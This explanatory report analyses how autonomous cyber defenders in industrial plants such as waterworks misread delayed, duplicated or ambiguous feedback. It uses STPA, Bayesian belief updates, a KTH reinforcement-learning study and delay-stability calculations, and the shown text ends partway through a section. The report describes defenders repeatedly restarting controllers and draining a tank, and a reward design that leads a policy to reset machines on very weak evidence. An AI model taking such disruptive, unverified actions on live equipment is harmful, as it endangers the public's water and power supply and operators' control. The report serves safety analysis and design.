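# How delayed or misread feedback makes autonomous defenders of industrial processes unsafe

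## Autonomous defenders and the control loops they act on

An autonomous defender is software that detects attacks on a system and responds without waiting for a person. On an office network, a bad response might lose somebody an afternoon's work. In a waterworks, a factory or a power grid, the same response can also change what pumps, valves and breakers do. The defender relies on feedback to find out what it has done, meaning measurements of the state of the equipment or of the effect of its own last action. Those measurements can arrive late or not at all, they can have more than one explanation, and an attacker can forge them.

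In a hypothetical case, a defender at a waterworks detects an odd command on its way to the controller that fills a storage tank, and restarts the controller. The controller then sends no readings for forty seconds. The defender treats a silent controller as one under attack, so it restarts the controller again, which prolongs the silence. While the controller is down, the inlet valve stays shut, and the tank drains as the town keeps drawing water. There may never have been an attacker, since the odd command could have come from a technician with a laptop.

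Every component here did what its makers intended, but together they form a problematic loop in which each restart produces the evidence for the next.

People consider autonomous defenders because attacks move faster than staff can respond. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of HermeticWiper, malware that Russia launched against Ukraine on the eve of the 2022 invasion and that stops computers from starting. Engineers analysed it within hours, but it was still disabling machines at least a month into the war. Lohn and colleagues also found that researchers had largely neglected software that acts on attacks, compared with software that detects them. Autonomous defenders fill that gap, but unlike detectors, they can act on their own mistakes without waiting for a person.

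### One water tank, from sensor to valve

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out most of the standard terms for the equipment in the story in its 2023 guide to securing industrial systems. The process is the part of a system that produces the output. In the story, it is the filling of the tank. This report also uses the word for computing operations that need protection, such as routing network traffic. A sensor measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller, or PLC, the small computer that runs valves, pumps and motors. The PLC compares the reading with a set point, say 3 metres, and signals the inlet valve to open or close. The level changes and the sensor measures it again. This repeated cycle of measuring, deciding and acting is called a control loop.

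A PLC repeats a scan cycle at a regular interval, reading its inputs, running its program and writing its outputs. Instrumentation Tools' *PLC Processor Scan*, a page on a question-and-answer site for engineers, gives 1 to 200 milliseconds as the typical cycle time. Very large programs can take more than a second, and the PLC may then miss events shorter than the cycle. According to Rockwell Automation's *Execution rules*, a page of one manufacturer's documentation, a cycle that exceeds its specified time continues and sets an overrun flag, and the program is no longer running in real time.

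A supervisory system above the PLC collects readings from many controllers, displays them to operators and sends down new set points. It receives far less data than the PLC does. NIST gives 5 seconds and 60 seconds as examples of how often a control centre might poll its field equipment. If the scan cycle is 100 milliseconds, a 60-second poll picks up one scan in 600. A database called a historian stores the plant's measurements over time. An intrusion detector runs alongside these systems and raises alarms when traffic or behaviour looks like an attack, but it doesn't respond to the attack itself. The defender acts on those alarms, perhaps using other readings as well.

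What makes the tank's control loop useful is negative feedback, which means that the response pushes against the error. Suppose the level is 8 centimetres too low and each correction removes a fraction *k* of whatever error remains. Then

*e*ₙ₊₁ = (1 − *k*) *e*ₙ

where *e*ₙ is the error after *n* corrections. With *k* = 0.5 the error goes 8, 4, 2, 1. Positive feedback means that the response adds to the error. Flip the sign, so that the factor becomes 1 + *k*, and the same *k* gives 8, 12, 18, 27. "Positive" is no compliment here.

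A correction in the right direction can still make the error grow if it is too large. With *k* = 2.5, every correction opposes the error but overshoots so far that the error goes 8, −12, 18, −27. A controller or defender that overcorrects can therefore do as much harm as one that pushes the wrong way.

### Two loops in one plant

The waterworks in the illustration has two loops running at once. In the regulating loop, a PLC reads a sensor and adjusts a valve to control the water. In the defence loop, the defender receives alarms and readings from the process, picks a response, carries it out, and receives more alarms and readings. The regulating loop runs many times a minute. The defence loop is usually slower, because its information has to pass through network equipment and detectors and wait for polling intervals, and because a response such as a restart takes a while to finish.

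NIST describes industrial control loops that nest or cascade, so that one loop's measurement determines the set point of another, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. In these arrangements, the outer loop sends set points that the inner loop can use, and an engineer can tune the two together. A defender, by contrast, restarts controllers, blocks messages and disconnects machines. The tank's control program has no input for these actions, so only their physical consequences reach it.

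NIST defines a disturbance as an undesired change in a variable applied to a system, one that tends to push the controlled variable the wrong way. A burst pipe is a disturbance to the tank, and so is a restart of its PLC. The Rockwell controllers clear all digital outputs driven by the input/output scan when they power up or switch into Run mode, so a valve that needs a steady signal to stay open will close at that moment, even if the program has no fault.

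Suppose the tank has a floor area of 20 square metres and the town draws 50 litres a second. With the inlet shut for 40 seconds, the tank loses 2,000 litres, or 2 cubic metres, and the level falls by 10 centimetres. The regulating loop can easily restore the level if it isn't interrupted. Five back-to-back restarts lower the level by half a metre because the loop has no time to refill the tank between them.

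The regulating loop can also trigger the defence loop. When the PLC comes back, it reads a low level and opens the valve wide, perhaps starting an extra pump as well. This is the correct reaction to a low tank, but the network doesn't normally carry that pattern of commands at that hour, so an intrusion detector that looks for unusual behaviour may well raise an alarm. The defender acts on the alarm, and so can interfere again even when the regulating loop is working perfectly and shrinking the error at each opportunity.

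Restarting is the crudest response, but gentler ones also have side effects. Security teams commonly divide their work after an attack into containment, eradication and recovery. For the tank, containment might mean blocking the network link to the PLC. The PLC would go on filling the tank to its last set point, but the operators and the defender would stop receiving the level. Eradication might mean reloading the PLC's program, which stops control until the reload finishes. Recovery from a backup might bring back last month's set point. An action can therefore disturb the process, stop the defender from observing it, or both, and a defender that receives only network data could easily fail to tell which has happened.

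NIST describes how the loss of readings alone could spread failures through a power grid. If the microwave network that carries a utility's supervisory traffic were disrupted, the lack of monitoring and control could take a large generating unit offline. A substation would then lose power, and the imbalance could spread into a wide-area blackout that disrupts water treatment and pipelines, among other services. NIST's example doesn't involve a defender, but one that cut the same microwave link to contain an intruder could set off the same chain of failures.

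Inaction can also be unsafe. An attacker who controls the PLC can hold the inlet open until the tank overflows, or shut it until the town runs out of water. A defender that was never allowed to disturb the process would be useless in those cases, so its designer has to know how large a disturbance its actions would cause instead of banning them all.

### Fixed rules, learned policies and language models

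Defenders differ in how they get from feedback to action, and each method takes its feedback in a different form.

The oldest method is a set of fixed rules. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), a report on a NATO workshop, puts preprogrammed agents at one end of a scale of capability. These agents respond only to specified stimuli, with actions from a preset list, which security teams call a playbook. The input is limited to the fields the rules mention, such as an alarm type, a machine's address and a count of failed logins. A major advantage is that an engineer can read a playbook and work out in advance what it will do about a silent PLC, though the engineer has to think of checking that case. *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025), an article by Frazer-Nash, a British engineering consultancy that develops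 alternatives to playbooks, says that playbooks scale badly and are poor at taking account of the mission or the context.

Reinforcement learning replaces the hand-written rules with trial and error. At each step the software receives an observation, which is a list of numbers describing the system, and chooses an action. It then gets a reward, a single number that scores the result. The mapping from observations to actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy, over a great many attempts and usually in a simulator, to make the expected value of

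*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

as large as possible. Here *r*₀, *r*₁ and so on are the successive rewards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Nobody tells the software which action was right. It finds out which actions tend to precede high totals.

The rewards therefore strongly influence the defender's behaviour, sometimes in ways the designer didn't intend. Suppose the designer deducts 20 points for each minute an attacker controls the PLC and 2 points for each restart, and an ignored attack lasts ten minutes. Ignoring a real attack then loses 200 points. If a restart reliably ends the attack, restarting gives a higher expected reward whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 2/200, or 1 per cent (leaving aside γ and the lost water). A well-trained policy would restart the PLC on very weak evidence of an attack, which is the correct choice under these rewards.

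The contents of the list of numbers also limit what such a policy can respond to. Kott and colleagues sort a defender's possible data into network traffic, event logs, hardware sensors, measurements from inside the operating system, and high-level inputs such as the goals of the mission. They note that machine-learning methods can't use this data in raw form, so somebody has to select features and convert them. If that person leaves out the tank level, or the time the sensor measured it, the policy can't learn to respond to either.

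A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, accepts text, so it can take alarm messages, log lines, the operating manual and a description of what the plant is for, and answer questions about what to do. It becomes an agent when other software lets its answers trigger actions. The ability to use text is valuable in a defender because the manual may well say that a particular PLC stops communicating for forty seconds after a restart, and a language model can use that information without retraining.

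The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight other agencies from seven countries describe drawbacks of language models in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). ("Operational technology" means programmable systems that act on the physical world.) Developers usually build randomness into a language model's output, so the same prompt can produce different responses. The model can also give a plausible but false answer. The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial plants. The randomness is a particular problem for an autonomous defender, because a defender that passes a test may later act differently on the same readings.

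Real designs can combine these methods. For example, a language model could summarise the logs for a learned policy, and fixed rules could veto actions the policy proposes. All of them share the problem in the tank example, because no method of choosing an action can recover information that never reached the defender.

### What operators use and what is still research

After interviewing experts inside and outside government, Lohn and colleagues reported in June 2023 that their study indicated no operational deployment of an autonomous cyber defence system. They focused mainly on defenders built with reinforcement learning, and on systems that choose and carry out responses. Automatic reactions are much older. NIST's guide describes intrusion prevention systems, which try to stop intrusions as well as report them, and protective relays in power grids, whose local programming lets them act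 without instructions from the control centre.

The fullest public record of an attempt to go further comes from Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) programme, which ran until March 2025 with funding from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a research arm of the Ministry of Defence. It aimed to develop military platforms that defend and repair themselves. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter*, from the programme's last months, reports over 100 tasks and more than £20 million of research. The strand on automated response and recovery had committed just under £10 million across 33 projects.

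Most of this work took place in simulators and emulated networks, but two projects got closer to machinery. The engineering firm BMT and a partner deployed cooperating reinforcement-learning agents on a stand-in for a Royal Navy ship's platform management system, which runs the ship's equipment. Another team put a "cyber first aid" agent on a drone system. According to the newsletter, the agent was successfully integrated in initial field trials, with more tests to follow.

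Frazer-Nash led the programme's work on defence concepts, so its account of these results is not independent. According to the newsletter, the team believes the naval trial was a world first. The company's May 2025 article drops that qualification and calls the trial a "world-first demonstration", but gives no figures for how well the agents defended the system or how their actions affected it. Connecting research code to industrial hardware is difficult, and the integration is a real achievement, but it is a much weaker claim than safe operation.

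The near-term uses listed in the newsletter are synthetic background traffic and an automated attacker, both for a military training range, and user trials of tools that help people understand an attack. All are useful, but none is a defender with permission to act. One of the smaller projects, on finding and repairing weaknesses in virtual machines, managed the remote scanning but ran out of time before it completed the repairs, and its scanner missed several of the flaws the team had planted.

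On the civilian side, CISA's December 2025 guidance lists established and potential uses of AI at each level of a plant. Some modern PLCs run small pre-trained models for tasks such as detecting anomalies locally or maintaining a known safe state. Higher up, models flag early signs of equipment trouble, predict maintenance needs and advise operators. The guidance lists autonomous defence among the functions of the business networks at the top, far from the physical process. CISA urges caution wherever AI directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and it advises keeping a person in the loop there.

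These sources don't establish whether any operator in 2026 has given a learned or language-model defender standing authority over live industrial equipment. The finding of Lohn and colleagues is three years old, Frazer-Nash's accounts stop in the spring of 2025, and CISA's list doesn't separate what plants already do from what they might do. A company that had given a defender this authority would also have good reasons not to disclose it. For now, the direct evidence on how AI defenders behave comes mostly from simulation and emulation, and the accidents worth learning from mainly involve older kinds of automated protection, which also relied on control loops they could misread.

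## Mapping how the state of the process reaches the defender

Whether a defender will misread its process depends partly on which measurements reach it, by what route and how late. Safety engineers can work this out with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which they model a system as a set of control loops and look for ways each controller could issue a harmful command. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) assume that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between parts that all work as designed, as well as from broken parts.

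One of their examples involves automated protection. A rental car company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Customers drove the cars onto ferries and switched off their engines, and when the ferries moved, the devices disabled the cars. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. The device was in effect a simple defender, with one measurement and one response. It correctly detected that the cars were moving, but its designers had treated theft as the only possible explanation.

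STPA has four steps. Analysts decide which losses to prevent, draw the control structure, list the control actions that could be unsafe, and work out how each could come about. Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA found every cause that older methods found, and others too, at a lower cost. This claim needs independent support, because Leveson created the method and their handbook refers readers to STPA workshops for details of the comparisons. The control structure diagram and the list of signals are useful whether or not the claim holds.

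### Drawing the tank's control structure

The analysis begins by identifying the losses to prevent, which at the waterworks might be a town without water or a flooded site. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. For the tank, the hazard is a level outside the safe operating range (the interval within which a process variable must stay), which might be 1 to 4 metres. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing component faults such as "the PLC fails" as hazards, because analysts who do so tend to overlook other routes to the same state, such as the defender draining the tank too far.

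In the diagram, each controller sits above whatever it controls, with commands running down and feedback running up. The tank is at the bottom, and the inlet valve and level sensor connect it to the PLC. Two controllers, the operators and the defender, sit above the PLC. The operators send it set points, and the defender can restart it, block its traffic or reload its program. The defender also receives alarms from the intrusion detector. Both controllers need to be in the diagram because they can issue conflicting commands if neither can detect what the other is doing. For example, an engineer reloading the PLC's program may trigger an alarm, and the defender may then restart the PLC halfway through the reload.

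An arrow in this diagram means that the designers intend a command or measurement to travel that way, not that the measurement arrives or that the equipment carries out the command. Even so, the diagram can show that a controller has the power to act but lacks the feedback to act safely.

To find out what feedback a controller needs, Leveson and Thomas start from its responsibilities. An aircraft's brake controller has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it must be able to tell that the aircraft is skidding, and for that it needs wheel speeds and motion sensors. The same reasoning works for the defender. Suppose it has to restart the PLC when an attacker controls it. To do this safely, it needs to establish:

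- whether an attacker controls the PLC;
- whether the tank can go without its inlet for the 40 seconds that a restart takes;
- whether the last restart has finished.

Alarms only help the defender determine whether there is an attacker. The defender in the waterworks illustration repeatedly restarted the PLC because it had no signal that the previous restart was still in progress.

### The signal inventory

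STPA diagrams are deliberately abstract at this stage and leave out sensors, network switches and databases. Those details determine how far a defender can trust a reading, so the next step is to list every signal it uses. This table lists them for the tank, with made-up but plausible values.

| Signal | Source | Sampling period | Buffering | Timestamp | Confirms the effect of an action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
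| Tank level | Level sensor, through the PLC | 0.1 s in the PLC; 5 s in the supervisory system | Server repeats the last value if the PLC is silent | Server's clock, renewed at every repeat | Yes, but not during a restart |
| Inlet valve command | PLC output | 5 s | Same as tank level | Same as tank level | No, only what the PLC ordered |
| Inlet flow | Flow meter with its own network link | 10 s | None | Meter's clock, at measurement | Yes, even during a restart |
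| Level history | Historian | One-minute averages | Batches every five minutes | Start of each minute | Only afterwards |
| PLC packet count | Intrusion detector | 30 s | Total held until the period ends | End of the period | No, only that the PLC is communicating |
| Intrusion alarm | Intrusion detector | Whenever a rule matches | Detector resends until it gets a receipt | Detector's clock, at the match | No |
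| Restart receipt | PLC's network module | Once per restart | None | Defender's clock, on arrival | Only that the command arrived |

The sampling period sets how often a fresh value can appear, but it is only part of a reading's age, which is the time between when the measurement was true and when the defender acts on it. A packet that crosses the switch at the start of a 30-second period is 30 seconds old when the detector releases the count. The oldest values in a historian batch are nearly five minutes old when they arrive. These figures are needed for a separate calculation of how much age the loop can tolerate.

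Buffering can hide the age of a reading. In the table, the supervisory server repeats the last level whenever the PLC sends no data, and puts a new timestamp on each copy, so old readings look current. If the level was 3.00 metres when the restart began, the defender receives that value about eight times in 40 seconds, while the town's use of 50 litres a second lowers the real level to 2.90 metres. Passing on the original measurement time, or marking the value as stale, would prevent this mistake.

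Each timestamp also needs a note of which clock it came from. Suppose the detector's clock runs 20 seconds fast. The detector raises an alarm at noon, and the defender restarts the PLC ten seconds later. The alarm is stamped 12:00:20, so it appears to follow the restart, and the defender could conclude that the attacker survived the restart and that it should restart the PLC again.

Designers are most likely to leave the last column of the table blank, because a signal can look like confirmation when it isn't. A restart receipt shows only that the PLC received the command. A valve command shows that the program is running and has ordered the valve to open, but the valve could still be stuck. The flow meter is the only signal in the table that shows water entering the tank while the PLC is down, because it has its own network link. The level and the valve command both pass through the PLC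 and the same server, so a single failure can freeze both.

Manuals give nominal values for most of these cells, but it is better to measure them. An engineer can close the inlet valve by hand, note the time, and record when each signal changes at the defender's end. The same test during a restart would reveal the repeated level reading.

### Tracing unsafe actions back to feedback

Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. Applied to the tank's defender, they give cases like these:

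- **Not acting:** the defender leaves the PLC alone while an attacker holds the inlet open and the tank is about to overflow.
- **Acting:** the defender restarts the PLC when the level is 1.05 metres, and the tank falls below its safe range before the inlet reopens.
- **Acting too early, too late or in the wrong order:** the defender reconnects the PLC to the network before changing the password that the attacker stole.
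- **Stopping too soon or continuing too long:** the defender blocks the PLC's traffic for six hours, and the operators can't adjust the set point for the evening demand.

The handbook describes the four categories as provably complete, but analysts can still miss cases because they have to think of the circumstances themselves. A single command can belong to several categories, depending on the state of the tank, so each entry has to state the circumstances that make the action unsafe. Leveson and Thomas insist that these be the true state of the system, not what the controller believes it to be. For example, "The defender restarts the PLC at 1.05 metres" is a proper entry, whereas "The defender restarts the PLC because it wrongly believes the tank is full" includes a cause.

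The next step is to identify causes. In STPA, each controller has a process model, the internal picture of the process that it uses to choose its actions. This model can be wrong for four reasons: the feedback may be incorrect, the controller may misinterpret or ignore correct feedback, the feedback may arrive late or never, or the designers may never have provided it. In the restart at 1.05 metres, the level sensor could have drifted, the defender could have mistaken a repeated value for a new one, the network could have delayed the reading, or the defender might have had no level input. Each cause needs a different repair, and a better sensor would fix only the drift.

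A controller can misjudge the state of the process even when every measurement is accurate. In one of the handbook's aircraft examples, wheel speed can briefly read zero while the anti-skid system is working. A brake controller that interprets zero as "stopped" would then release the brakes in the middle of a landing. A silent PLC is ambiguous in the same way. To cover attacks, Leveson and Thomas add the possibility that someone deliberately forged, delayed or blocked the feedback.

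They also note that a controller may assume its earlier command worked, especially when it gets no feedback about the result. The command could have been lost on the way, or the equipment could have received it and done nothing. A defender makes this mistake if it marks the PLC as clean as soon as it sends the restart command, before it has any evidence that the restart happened.

STPA is a worst-case method, so it doesn't give the probability of any of these failures or the number of seconds that counts as too late. The handbook's examples leave such limits as "TBD". When a reading has several possible explanations, the defender needs some way to weigh them.

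### Turning ambiguous readings into a belief

A defender can rarely observe directly whether an attacker controls a machine, a situation known as partial observability. The defender usually handles this by maintaining a belief, which is an estimate of the probability of each state it can't observe, and updating it with each reading.

Suppose the defender starts with a 5 per cent belief that an attacker controls an engineering workstation. The odds are then 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Then the workstation's traffic spikes. If such spikes occur in 50 per cent of periods during an attack and in 10 per cent of periods otherwise, a spike is five times likelier under attack. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds times this ratio:

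(1/19) × 5 = 5/19

Odds of 5 to 19 equal a probability of 5/24, or about 21 per cent. A second, independent spike multiplies the odds by five again, to 25 to 19, which is about 57 per cent. If the next period is quiet instead, the probability drops from 21 per cent to about 13 per cent, because a quiet period has a 50 per cent chance under attack and a 90 per cent chance otherwise.

The "second spike" might instead be the first one reported again, because the detector got no receipt and resent its message. Nothing new has happened on the network, so the correct probability of an attack is still 21 per cent. A defender that counts the copy as new evidence raises its estimate to 57 per cent, and a third delivery raises it to 87 per cent. If it acts whenever an attack is more likely than not, it would reset the workstation because of one spike and a lost receipt. The defender can discard the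 copies if each message carries a sequence number or the time at the source. This is why the inventory should record buffering and timestamps.

Two spikes can also be separate measurements without being independent. Backups might cause many of the innocent spikes, and a backup usually lasts longer than one period. After one spike, another might then follow 80 per cent of the time without an attack and 90 per cent of the time with one. Because the second spike is only slightly more likely under attack, it should raise the belief only from 21 per cent to about 23 per cent. Sequence numbers can't reveal this dependence, so the designers have to know which events in the plant produce runs of similar readings.

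The result also depends on the defender's prior belief. With a prior of 0.1 per cent instead of 5 per cent, two independent spikes raise that belief to only 2.4 per cent. Someone has to choose the prior, and a plant that has never been attacked has little data to base it on.

A full update also accounts for changes between readings. In symbols, if *b*(*s′*) is the old belief that the system is in state *s′*, the defender has taken action *d* and has then received observation *o*, the new belief in state *s* is

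*b*ₙₑw(*s*) = *Z*(*o* | *s*, *d*) × Σ *T*(*s* | *s′*, *d*) *b*(*s′*) / η

The sum runs over all the old states *s′*. *T* is the probability of moving from *s′* to *s* when the defender takes action *d*. *Z* is the probability of the observation if the new state is *s*, and η scales the beliefs so that they add up to 1. The defender uses the formula to predict where the system has gone and then correct the prediction with the reading.

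If no reading arrives, the defender updates its belief from the prediction alone. Assume that *T* gives a clean workstation a 2 per cent chance of falling to an attacker in each 30-second period. After ten periods without data, a 5 per cent belief that the workstation is compromised grows to 22 per cent, slightly higher than a real spike would have raised it. Some growth is reasonable, because the defender has less information about the machine than it had five minutes earlier. But the size of the growth comes entirely from the 2 per cent, which is an assumption about the attacker.

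### The KTH defender and its two tanks

In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (September 2026), Le and Stadler of KTH Royal Institute of Technology based a defender for two water tanks on this formula. They emulated the plant in software containers, which run the controllers and network services, simulate the tanks, and exchange messages in a real industrial protocol.

Three supervisory hosts, two with operator displays and one engineering workstation, can each control both tanks through two PLCs. The attacker starts inside the business network, finds the supervisory hosts, scans one and breaks into it. It then inspects how that host controls the PLCs before tampering with a tank. The defender can't observe any of this. Every 30 seconds it gets six packet counts from an intrusion detector that receives a copy of the traffic at a switch. One count covers traffic between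 the parts of the network, three cover each supervisory host's traffic with the business network, and two cover each PLC's traffic with the supervisory hosts' part of the network.

The defender can respond by resetting one host, one tank process or everything, or it can do nothing. A reset reboots the machine, renews its credentials and changes its network address, and can briefly interrupt operations. Le and Stadler score the defender by penalties. In each period, a host adds 0.2 once the attacker has scanned it, 1.5 after a break-in and 3.5 after the inspection, while a corrupted tank adds 10. Resetting a host adds 2 and resetting a tank process adds 3, so resetting everything adds 12.

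The hidden state consists of the attacker's progress on each host, the condition of each tank and the attacker's last action, and has 7,500 possible values. To use the belief formula, the defender needs the probability of each set of packet counts in every state and after every action. With seven possible actions, that makes 52,500 combinations of state and action. Le and Stadler estimated that they would need about 2,000 measurements for each combination, or roughly 100 million in total, but they collected 40,000 in 14 days of running the emulated plant.

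Because there was so little data, the estimate covered only how the counts depend on the attacker's current action and left out the defender's own action. This is a serious omission for a defence loop, because a reset also changes the traffic. In the emulation, when a PLC restarts with a new address, the system has to send that address to the supervisory hosts before they can communicate with it again. A belief based on the simplified estimate can attribute unusual counts only to the attacker's actions, even when the defender caused them.

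Updating the exact belief over 7,500 states at each step was too slow for training, so the strongest of the three defenders approximates it with a particle filter, which uses 500 sampled guesses of the hidden state. *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (Le and Stadler, 2025) describes a version of this method for CAGE-2, a simulated office network that many research groups use as a benchmark. The program picks one of its old guesses at random and runs it forward in a simulator with the defender's last action. It keeps the result if the simulated observation matches the real one and discards it otherwise, repeating the process until it has a full set of new guesses. The belief in a state is then the share of guesses in that state, so if 104 of 500 have an attacker on the workstation, the belief is 20.8 per cent.

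In the tank study, the policy receives only a summary of the 500 guesses, which gives the share of guesses separately for each host, each tank and the attacker's last action. This keeps the input small but loses information about combinations. If 20 per cent of the guesses have an attacker on one display host and 20 per cent have an attacker on the other, the summary doesn't show whether these are the same guesses. They could describe one attacker on both machines or two competing explanations of the same spike.

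Le and Stadler trained the policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator for about an hour, then tested it on the emulated plant against three kinds of attacker. One takes the shortest path to a tank, one explores the network first, and one adapts by avoiding recently reset machines. Each test ran for 20 episodes of 100 periods, or about 17 hours per attacker.

For comparison, Le and Stadler trained a policy that received the true state and the attacker's actions. The policy with 500 guesses did nearly as well against all three attackers, both in the simulator and on the emulated plant. It did worse on the emulated plant than in the simulator, as they had expected, because the model only approximates the plant. It also beat two policies that received raw packet counts instead of a belief. One of these received the latest six counts and the other received the counts from the last four periods,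 and the longer history tended to give worse results.

It is harder to judge how close the results came to those with full visibility, because the study presents the costs as plots. The training curves show the logarithm of the cost, so a gap of just 0.1 means a difference of about 10 per cent.

The more important qualification is that the defender's model contains the attacker's strategy, which the defender needs to predict the attacker's next move and update its guesses. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out that the best agent is therefore working from a description of its adversary. The policy that came close to full visibility couldn't observe the attacker, but it had a rule for how that attacker behaves in every state. Real defenders seldom have such a rule. Gao, Li and Hammar (2026), in *Agentic Incident Response through Digital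 Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, assume that the attacker's tactics are generally unknown.

An attacker who breaks in and then waits a week would fit none of the three strategies, and the guesses would become less accurate over time. The defender could also make the opposite error and reset a healthy tank when there is no attacker. Every test included an attacker who was already in the business network, so the reported costs don't show how often this would happen in a real plant, which might run for years without an attack.

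Pogorelec considers belief tracking the part of the study that operators could reuse without the learning, for instance in a console that shows the probability that an attacker has broken into each host. One of the baselines, a fixed rule, supports this. It multiplies each belief by the penalty for that state and resets the machine if the result passes a threshold based on the penalty for a reset. With a threshold of 3 for a tank, it would reset at a belief above 30 per cent. The rule did worse than the learned policy in the simulator, but engineers can read and check it. The console would still need a model of the attacker and traffic measurements from attacks on a copy of the operator's own network, and its percentages would be no more reliable than these inputs.

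Le and Stadler's defender also scores badly on the inventory. All six of its signals are packet counts, and none shows how an action affected the water. It can reset a tank process, but it doesn't receive the tank's level. The penalty for a reset is 3 whether the tank is at 3 metres, where losing 10 centimetres hardly matters, or at 1.05 metres, where the same loss takes it out of its safe range. Le and Stadler say they haven't yet considered operational safety and plan to add safety constraints when they test the approach on an industrial testbed.

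Their model also treats every reset as successful and immediate, which builds the flaw described in the STPA handbook into its transition formula. After a reset, all 500 guesses show the host in its clean state. If the reset had failed on a real network and the attacker were still on the machine, no guess would represent this. The model's rules then require the attacker to discover, scan and break into the host again, one step per period, so at least 90 seconds would pass before any guess could show the attacker on the host again.

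Two related designs show what better feedback might look like, though neither controls a physical process. In the CAGE-2 benchmark, the defender can spend a turn analysing a host to find out whether the attacker has access to it. If a spike leaves the belief at 57 per cent, the defender can therefore check before deciding on a reset. Gao and colleagues use a language model to help plan responses for networks of servers. They keep a separate belief about whether each stage of recovery is complete on each machine, so a server doesn't automatically count as restored once the command to restore it has been sent. The tank's defender could keep such a belief about the last restart, and raise it only when the flow meter shows water entering the tank.

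## Calculating how much delay the loop can tolerate

The signal inventory gives the age of each reading. The age that the defence loop can tolerate depends on how fast the process changes and how strongly the defender corrects it. A level reading from 30 seconds ago is recent enough for a reservoir that takes a day to fill, but too old for a tank that can overflow in 20 seconds.

Delay can make a loop oscillate, even when nothing is close to overflowing. It can also make a single response miss its deadline. These problems need separate calculations because a defender can be fast enough to avoid one but too slow to avoid the other.

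### The limits for a continuous correction

Suppose the defender has cut off a suspect PLC and is adjusting the tank's inlet valve itself. Let *x* be how far the level is below its set point. The defender changes the level at a rate proportional to the error, but the error it uses is τ seconds old:

d*x*/d*t* = −*k* *x*(*t* − τ)

Here *k* is the fraction of the error that the defender removes per second, not per correction as in the earlier tank example. With *k* = 0.05 per second, an error of 40 millimetres produces a correction of 2 millimetres per second. The delay τ runs from the measurement to the effect of the correction. It is the sum of the observation, decision and execution delays, and *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) explains that only this total matters for choosing an action.

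Without a delay, the error shrinks smoothly towards zero. With a delay, the defender is still responding to an old error when the level reaches its set point, so the level overshoots, then overshoots again in the other direction. Whether these swings die out depends only on the product *k*τ.

Wang (2014), in *On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions*, derives the limits using elementary mathematics. The method is to try a solution of the form *x* = *e*^(λ*t*), which turns the equation into

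λ = −*k* *e*^(−λτ)

The number λ can be complex, λ = *a* + *bi*. The real part *a* determines whether the error grows or shrinks, and *b* determines how fast it oscillates. At the boundary between growing and shrinking, *a* is zero. Putting λ = *bi* into the equation and separating the real and imaginary parts gives

0 = *k* cos(*b*τ) and *b* = *k* sin(*b*τ)

The smallest positive solution of the left-hand equation is *b*τ = π/2. The sine is then 1, so *b* = *k* and *k*τ = π/2, or about 1.57. The swings die out if *k*τ is below this value and grow if it is above.

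At the limit, one full swing takes 2π/*b* seconds, which equals 4τ. *Delayed control driven oscillations in plant roots* (2026) gives the same result for the same equation. The correction is a quarter of a cycle late, so it is strongest as the level passes its set point, where no correction is needed, and zero when the level is furthest from it. This can help with diagnosis, because steady swings in a process variable with a period of about four times the loop's delay are more likely to come from the loop itself than from an attacker.

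To find when the error returns to zero without oscillating at all, let λ be a real negative number, −*s*. Multiplying the equation by τ and rearranging it gives

*k*τ = *s*τ × *e*^(−*s*τ)

As *s*τ increases from zero, the right-hand side rises to a maximum of 1/*e* at *s*τ = 1 and then falls. If *k*τ is greater than 1/*e* (about 0.368), no real *s* satisfies the equation, so the error must oscillate. Haskovec (2020) confirms in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* that this limit is exact. When *k*τ is between 1/*e* and π/2, the error repeatedly crosses zero, but the swings shrink.

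With *k* = 0.05 per second, the loop is stable up to a delay of about 31 seconds and free of oscillation up to about 7.4 seconds. Halving *k* doubles both limits.

Designing for 30 seconds of delay is unwise when the limit is 31. Swings take a very long time to die out that close to the limit, and a small change in the process can make them grow. For example, if the waterworks normally runs two connected tanks and closes one for cleaning, the same valve movement changes the level twice as fast. This doubles *k* and cuts the limit to about 16 seconds, even though the defender hasn't changed.

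The equation assumes a constant delay and a correction proportional to the error. It suits actions that can vary in size, such as moving a valve, changing a set point or limiting the rate of network traffic. Restarting or disconnecting a machine cannot be done partially, so those actions need a different calculation.

### Readings that arrive every 30 seconds

A defender that polls its sensors doesn't correct continuously. Suppose it receives a reading every 30 seconds and applies one correction until the next. With *k* = 0.05 per second, each correction removes 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 times the error in the reading. If the reading is fresh, the error after *n* + 1 periods is

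*x*ₙ₊₁ = *x*ₙ − 1.5*x*ₙ = −0.5*x*ₙ

The defender overshoots by half the error each time, so the error settles. If each reading is one period old, the error becomes

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *x*ₙ − 1.5*x*ₙ₋₁

Substituting *x*ₙ = *z*ⁿ gives *z*² − *z* + 1.5 = 0. The two solutions are complex conjugates whose product is 1.5, so each has a size of √1.5, or about 1.22. The error therefore swings back and forth, growing by an average factor of about 1.22 per step.

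In the table, a disturbance suddenly leaves the level 64 millimetres too low. Negative numbers mean that the level is too high. In the last column, the readings are still one period old, but the defender corrects by only a quarter of the measured error each time instead of one and a half times that error.

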